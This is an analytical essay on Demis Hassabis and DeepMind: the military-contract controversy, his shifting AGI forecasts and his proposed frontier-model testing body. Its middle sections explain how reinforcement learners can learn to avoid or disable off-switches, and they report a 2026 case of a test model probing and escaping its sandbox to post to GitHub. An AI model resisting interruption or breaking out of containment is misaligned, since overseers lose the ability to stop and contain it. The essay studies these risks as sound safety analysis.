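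Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October 2026. She had joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing power through electricity grids more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she began to doubt her role when she learned about Project Nimbus, Google's contract to supply cloud and AI services to Israel. The day after the Pentagon agreement became public, she used sick leave and holiday to stop working.

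Her objection went further than that of Turner, who would have accepted a military contract with enforceable limits. She no longer believed that DeepMind's technology would do more good than harm, and in her resignation letter she called the race to deploy AI agents in today's society "a terrible idea". IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* repeats her earlier remarks to Bloomberg that Google answered its workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership.

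### "Nothing's changed about our principles"

Hassabis made this claim to Perrigo in April 2025, two months after announcing the revision. But in its report on responsible AI, Google (2026) refers to "our AI Principles, which we updated last year". Hassabis himself had said "we've updated things recently" a few sentences before he denied that anything had changed.

He has a partial defence. He told Perrigo the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and the 2018 text did contain that test. That text also excluded technology whose purpose violated international law and human rights, and the new announcement keeps a commitment to both.

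However, under the old ban, Google would not build a weapon whose main purpose was to injure people, no matter how large the expected benefits. Since February 2025 Google has been free to build such a weapon if it judges the benefits large enough, so the claim about the principles is false. Hassabis's statement to Axios in February that Google's "values" and "intent" had not changed may be sincere and is hard to disprove.

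### Did Google break a binding promise?

The 2014 condition was probably part of a contract, but it is unclear who could have enforced it. If the contract was between Google and DeepMind, Google controlled both parties after the sale. If the founders were parties in their own right, they could have objected or released Google from the condition, and Hassabis supported the change. Either way, the public and DeepMind's staff had no say. The 2018 Principles were company policy, which Google could rewrite. The pledge on autonomous weapons has no legal force, but Google could not cancel it by changing its own policy, because DeepMind and its leaders had made it to the public.

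If Hassabis's wording of the 2014 condition is accurate, Google broke the condition unless the founders had waived it. A contract for prototypes that improve "military advantage" plainly has a military purpose. Gemini comes from the merged laboratory of 2023, which kept DeepMind's name and which Hassabis was running, though a lawyer might argue that the condition covered only the company Google bought. Mallaby, a sympathetic biographer, acknowledges in the TBPN Digest interview that Hassabis slipped on the military commitment.

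The narrower version of the ban, which covered only weapons, is harder to judge. Reuters notes that the military uses classified networks for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. The agreement therefore seems to permit what that version would have forbidden, but nobody has shown publicly that Gemini has helped to aim a weapon.

Turner thinks the signatories also broke the 2018 pledge by staying, because Google now supplies AI without binding restrictions to a military that wants autonomous weapons. Failing to prohibit a use is arguably different from supporting it, but this defense is weaker because Google can't find out what the military is doing. Hassabis and Legg therefore have no reliable way of knowing whether they are keeping their pledge.

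### Was the change justified?

Hassabis has a reasonable case against a total ban on military work. Armed forces need protection from cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and DeepMind may be unusually good at providing it. He also touches briefly on a democratic argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses AI but not Google's managers, so perhaps a company should not decide which lawful policies its government may pursue.

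Google did not need to delete its 2018 exclusions for any of this, because they already allowed defensive work on cybersecurity and biology. The wide availability of AI is also a weak reason for deleting them, since it means the Pentagon could get what it needed elsewhere if Google declined. Hassabis told Perrigo that open models were "maybe not quite as good" as the best private ones, and the Pentagon is presumably paying partly for that difference.

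A stronger defence is that refusing would have achieved little. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms and that xAI would have supplied its models anyway. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. Google had also just seen what happened to Anthropic. But if Google had also refused, the Pentagon would have had fewer leading models to choose from, and Turner thinks an earlier show of independence might have united the companies behind common limits.

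The democratic argument also depends on laws that set limits. No US statute specifically bans lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive requires human judgement over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite it. Axios reported the week Google signed that Congress was far from passing any restrictions on military AI. The phrase "any lawful government purpose" therefore leaves many of the limits to the Pentagon, which is the customer.

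## What Hassabis said about AI risk and timing, then and now

In late 2014 Elon Musk wrote that AI might do something seriously dangerous within five years, or ten at most. Hassabis answered him in February 2015, when Nature published DeepMind's Atari results, telling the Guardian that there were risks to bear in mind but that the technology people needed to worry about was still "decades away". Around the same time, he described DeepMind, whose best program was then playing Breakout, as on the "first rungs" of the ladder.

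His tone was much the same around the match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, when he told The Verge that he expected phone assistants to improve subtly within two or three years and dramatically after five or more. That was a good forecast, since ChatGPT came out less than seven years later. Suleyman also said in 2016 that the risks people feared were decades away. The year before, he had told a London audience that talk of existential risk distracted from more pressing problems, and he had compared AI to washing machines and tractors, which people build and control.

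Hassabis disputed how urgent the danger was more than whether it existed. In 2015 he signed two open letters from the Future of Life Institute, one calling for research to keep AI safe and beneficial and the other calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He thought researchers should start on safety early because they had time.

Hassabis suspected that he had talked Stephen Hawking out of his reservations about AI. If so, the effect did not last. In October 2016, eight months after the profile, Hawking said in Cambridge that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

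Interest in AI's dangers at DeepMind predates the company. Hassabis and Shane Legg first came together over Legg's 2009 lecture on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century and gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. Hassabis has since said that the founders saw DeepMind in 2010 as a twenty-year project, ending around 2030. "Decades away", counted from 2015, means 2035 at the earliest. He may have expected AI to become dangerous only some years after it became general, or he may have been more reassuring in public than DeepMind's own plan justified.

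### Safely interruptible agents

DeepMind was already studying how to control more capable systems. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, addresses the problem of switching them off. People who supervise a robot will sometimes have to stop it. But a reinforcement learner repeats whatever has brought it more reward, so it may learn to avoid interruptions that reduce its reward, for example by disabling the switch, or to provoke interruptions that increase it.

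Orseau and Armstrong's example is a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching is more valuable, so the designers give a larger reward for it. When it rains, a person stops the robot and brings it in. Its learning doesn't separate these interruptions from the task, so it may learn that going outside is a poor choice even on dry days.

They treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy, its rule for choosing actions. If π is the robot's own policy and π′ is the one the operator imposes ("go back inside"), the robot actually follows the mixture

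θI × π′ + (1 − θI) × π

The value of I is between 0 and 1 and depends on the situation. For example, it might be 1 when it rains and 0 when it is dry. θ (theta) is the probability that the robot obeys a call to stop. An agent is safely interruptible if, however often the operator interrupts it, its own policy approaches the best policy for a future without interruptions. θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly towards 1, because a robot that always obeyed from the start might never learn what happens when it carries on in the rain.

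Q-learning, the method behind DQN, meets this definition under suitable conditions. Its target uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Sarsa, another method, uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose stepping outside earns no immediate reward, fetching a box from there is worth 10, and going back in is worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Q-learning target for stepping outside is 0.9 × 10 = 9, with or without an interruption. The Sarsa target is 9 when nobody interferes and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 when the operator sends the robot back. If that happens half the time, the average is 6.3. If staying inside is worth 7, the Q-learning robot still learns to go out, while the Sarsa robot learns to stay in.

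A small change fixes Sarsa. When computing the target, the algorithm draws the next action from the robot's own policy instead of using the action the operator imposed. The interruption still changes what the robot does, but it no longer affects what the robot learns about the value of going outside.

This neat result covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, and it holds only in the long run, for agents that keep exploring. It doesn't protect against a system that already knows what an off-switch is, as a language model does from human writing, and can plan around it before anyone has pressed it. Developers also commonly train language models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the behaviour the model produces, so these methods lack Q-learning's natural immunity to the effects of interruption.

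A 2026 case shows how much the practical problem has changed. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model in a sandbox, a closed environment without general internet access. The model received conflicting instructions, one of which was to post a result on GitHub. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the model spent an hour finding weaknesses in the sandbox, then broke out to post the result. OpenAI paused its deployment of the model and built new safeguards.

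### From decades to two or three years

Hassabis became more openly worried after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off a race between the large AI labs. In January 2023 he told Time that he would advocate "not moving fast and breaking things". That March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Hassabis did not sign it, and doubted that anyone could get every developer and country to stop together.

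He did sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, in May 2023. It ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Legg and Suleyman also signed, eight years after Suleyman's remark about tractors. The statement commits its signatories to very little, since it names no policy or date. But it is hard to imagine Hassabis signing it in that form in 2015, when his main message was that people had decades to prepare.

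His forecasts moved in the same direction. Fortune (2023) reported that he had spoken about the coming years at a Wall Street Journal conference earlier that May. 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, writes that he kept to one estimate for a long time and first loosened it at the start of 2026. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) covers his forecasts from that spring and summer, including one from a Stanford talk that McDowell (2026) wrote up. Kanchwala relays the latest forecast, from an October Wall Street Journal profile, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

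| Date | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | Worrying technology is "decades away" | The Guardian |
| May 2023 | "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" | Fortune |
| Before 2026 | AGI in five to ten years at least | 程 |
| April 2026 | A very good chance of AGI within five years | 澎湃新闻 |
| June 2026 | Three to five years, give or take a year | 澎湃新闻 |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | Kanchwala |

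The first two rows are not strictly forecasts of AGI, and Hassabis's timeline shortened less steadily than the table suggests. Kanchwala notes that he gave longer windows at Davos and at a summit in India in early 2026. The passage of time also accounts for some of the shortening. Three to five years from June 2026 runs from mid-2029 to mid-2031, and two to three years from October runs from late 2028 to late 2029. In four months he brought the near end of his range forward by about eight months and the far end by about twenty. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told the Journal. The near end now falls in 2028, the year for which Legg gave even odds in 2011.

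His reasons for the latest change are less clear than the forecasts themselves. In April he named computing power as the biggest bottleneck. 澎湃新闻 links the October forecast partly to progress at Isomorphic Labs, but a system specialised in drug design is weak evidence about when a general one will arrive. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted in January 2025 that AI would beat almost all humans at almost all tasks within two to three years. As Kanchwala points out, the two men define their target differently, and they could agree on a timeline and both be wrong.

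### What would count as AGI

Hassabis has kept his definition of AGI fairly constant. His July 2026 essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, describes AGI as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities the brain has". A system that writes excellent software but can't learn a new skill as a person does would fail this standard. According to 程, Hassabis isn't much impressed by high scores on fixed tests of science questions or programming either, because he thinks they show improvement only on narrow tasks.

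He has proposed an "Einstein test" for the missing ability, original thought. In Kanchwala's version, developers would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. In 程's version, the system would have only knowledge from before 1901 and would try to derive what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity and the explanation of the photoelectric effect.

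Either version would be hard to run. The developers would have to keep every trace of later physics out of the training data, and much less text survives from before 1911 than today's models learn from, so a system might fail for lack of data rather than lack of intelligence. The test also fits the definition only loosely, because nearly every person would fail it, and a system could pass it while lacking other abilities that every human has. It is better understood as a test for one ability that Hassabis thinks current systems lack, and it doesn't settle how he would recognise the other abilities.

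Hassabis expects AGI to have perhaps ten times the effect of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. The economics writer Noah Smith took this literally and worked out the growth it would require. American living standards rose about fivefold between 1870 and 1970, so ten times the effect in a tenth of the time would mean a fiftyfold rise in ten years, or growth of 48% a year. Hassabis probably meant it more loosely. In a Davos conversation with Amodei published by the World Economic Forum, he said that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory".

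### A standards body for frontier models

The July essay also contains his most detailed policy proposal, a US standards body that would test the most capable models before release. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. AI companies would likewise provide most of the new body's funding, which would have to be large enough to hire good researchers and run large tests.

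The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above the body's thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", regardless of where it was made or whether its developer let others download it. Less capable models, such as those from most universities and startups, would be exempt.

At first, AI companies would submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The testers would look for dangerous abilities in areas like cyberattacks and biology, and for signs that an AI agent deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Government agencies and national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The companies would help design the early tests, but eventually the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", frontier models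 would have to pass it before being released in the United States.

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the watchdog to have a board with an independent majority and ideally to be running before the end of 2026 (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He called the AI-driven cyber risks of the time "warning shots". He wanted to move quickly because he thought that within 18 months, models that anyone can download could have the same cyber abilities, and worse biological and nuclear ones. In June the government had used an export-control order to freeze Anthropic's two strongest models overnight, and Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call".

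The essay mentions a slowdown only briefly. If the situation became serious enough, the body could tighten its demands, "including coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This partly answers Hassabis's own doubts of 2023, because a shared institution could give competitors a way to slow down together. He doesn't say what finding would trigger a slowdown, who would order it or how anyone would check that a laboratory had complied.

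### Objections and the case for a first step

People who rarely agree liked the proposal. Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, endorsed it, and Altman and Musk called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had generally opposed AI regulation as an adviser to President Trump, thought it better than direct government control. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei broadly agreed on independent testing before release, although Amodei wanted an agency more like the one that regulates aviation.

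Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, understood the pragmatic case for starting with volunteers but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Hassabis's condition for making it mandatory is that the tests work, but he sets no deadline and doesn't say who would decide whether they work. If the companies sat on the board that decided, they could postpone their own regulation by finding fault with the tests.

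FINRA's record gives some grounds for this worry. Kahn cites its former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who said its fines were so low that some large brokerages would rather pay them than obey the rules. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. A consulting firm searched public records and found at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. And FINRA has legal authority over its members, which the AI body would lack at first.

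A larger gap is that the 30-day review applies only when a company plans to release a model. A laboratory could use a dangerous model internally, even to build its successor, without any review. OpenAI's sandbox case happened during internal testing, before any release. Hassabis warns in the essay about systems that improve themselves, which a developer would presumably run in-house first.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligence could kill everyone, complained that the body would find out whether models were dangerous but had no plan for what to do if they were. In the mandatory version, a model that failed could not be sold in the United States. That is a sensible response to a model that helps people make weapons, but it does little about a model that its own developers can't control, which would still be running on their computers.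 Soares also objected to the essay's mild remark that "even the experts disagree", because some of those experts put the chance of total catastrophe at about 5% and others at 50% or more.

The body could still be useful, even though these objections show that it would not be enough. Someone has to develop reliable tests before any law can require a model to pass them, and both a strict regulator and an international treaty would need people who know how to examine a model. A body that started with volunteers could develop that skill while Congress argued. If its approval became necessary for selling in the United States, other countries might rely on it too, as many rely on American decisions about medicines, though Kahn notes that this would not reach a model built for a foreign army. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi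 and Kat Duffy argued that the success of such a regulator would depend on how it was designed. Hassabis left out the two design choices that matter most here, a fixed date for making the tests mandatory and coverage of internal models.

The administration took up the idea and circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Google, instead signed a White House accord. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed it up as an instruction to "police yourselves". Each company is supposed to have internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump,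 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It has no common examiner and no test that a model must pass. It is broader than Hassabis's plan in one respect, since its controls are meant to cover training as well as release.

### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

In the October interview with the Wall Street Journal, as Kanchwala relays it, Hassabis argued that governments that write rules for a technology before anyone understands it will almost certainly write bad ones. Three months earlier, he had wanted a new oversight body set up within months.

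The two positions are compatible up to a point. The July plan avoids detailed legislation, revises its tests perhaps every quarter and makes them compulsory only after they have proved effective. Someone who fears bad rules could reasonably prefer that to a statute that fixes today's tests for a decade. Hassabis was also still worried. About a week before the interview appeared, he reportedly told a summit in Dublin that a serious security incident was likely within about two years unless companies and governments raised their standards.

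But he drew opposite conclusions from the same fact. In July he wrote that progress was "outpacing our understanding of the technology" and treated this as a reason to act quickly, but in October he treated the lack of understanding as a reason to hold back. In September his biographer, Mallaby, had also argued for acting quickly, saying in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that the sooner regulation came, the better.

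Hassabis's forecast makes waiting harder to defend. In 2015 he could advise patience because he thought the danger was decades away. If AGI is two to three years away, a new body would have to hire staff, develop and prove its tests, and obtain legal force by 2028 or 2029. As of October 2026, nobody had set one up.
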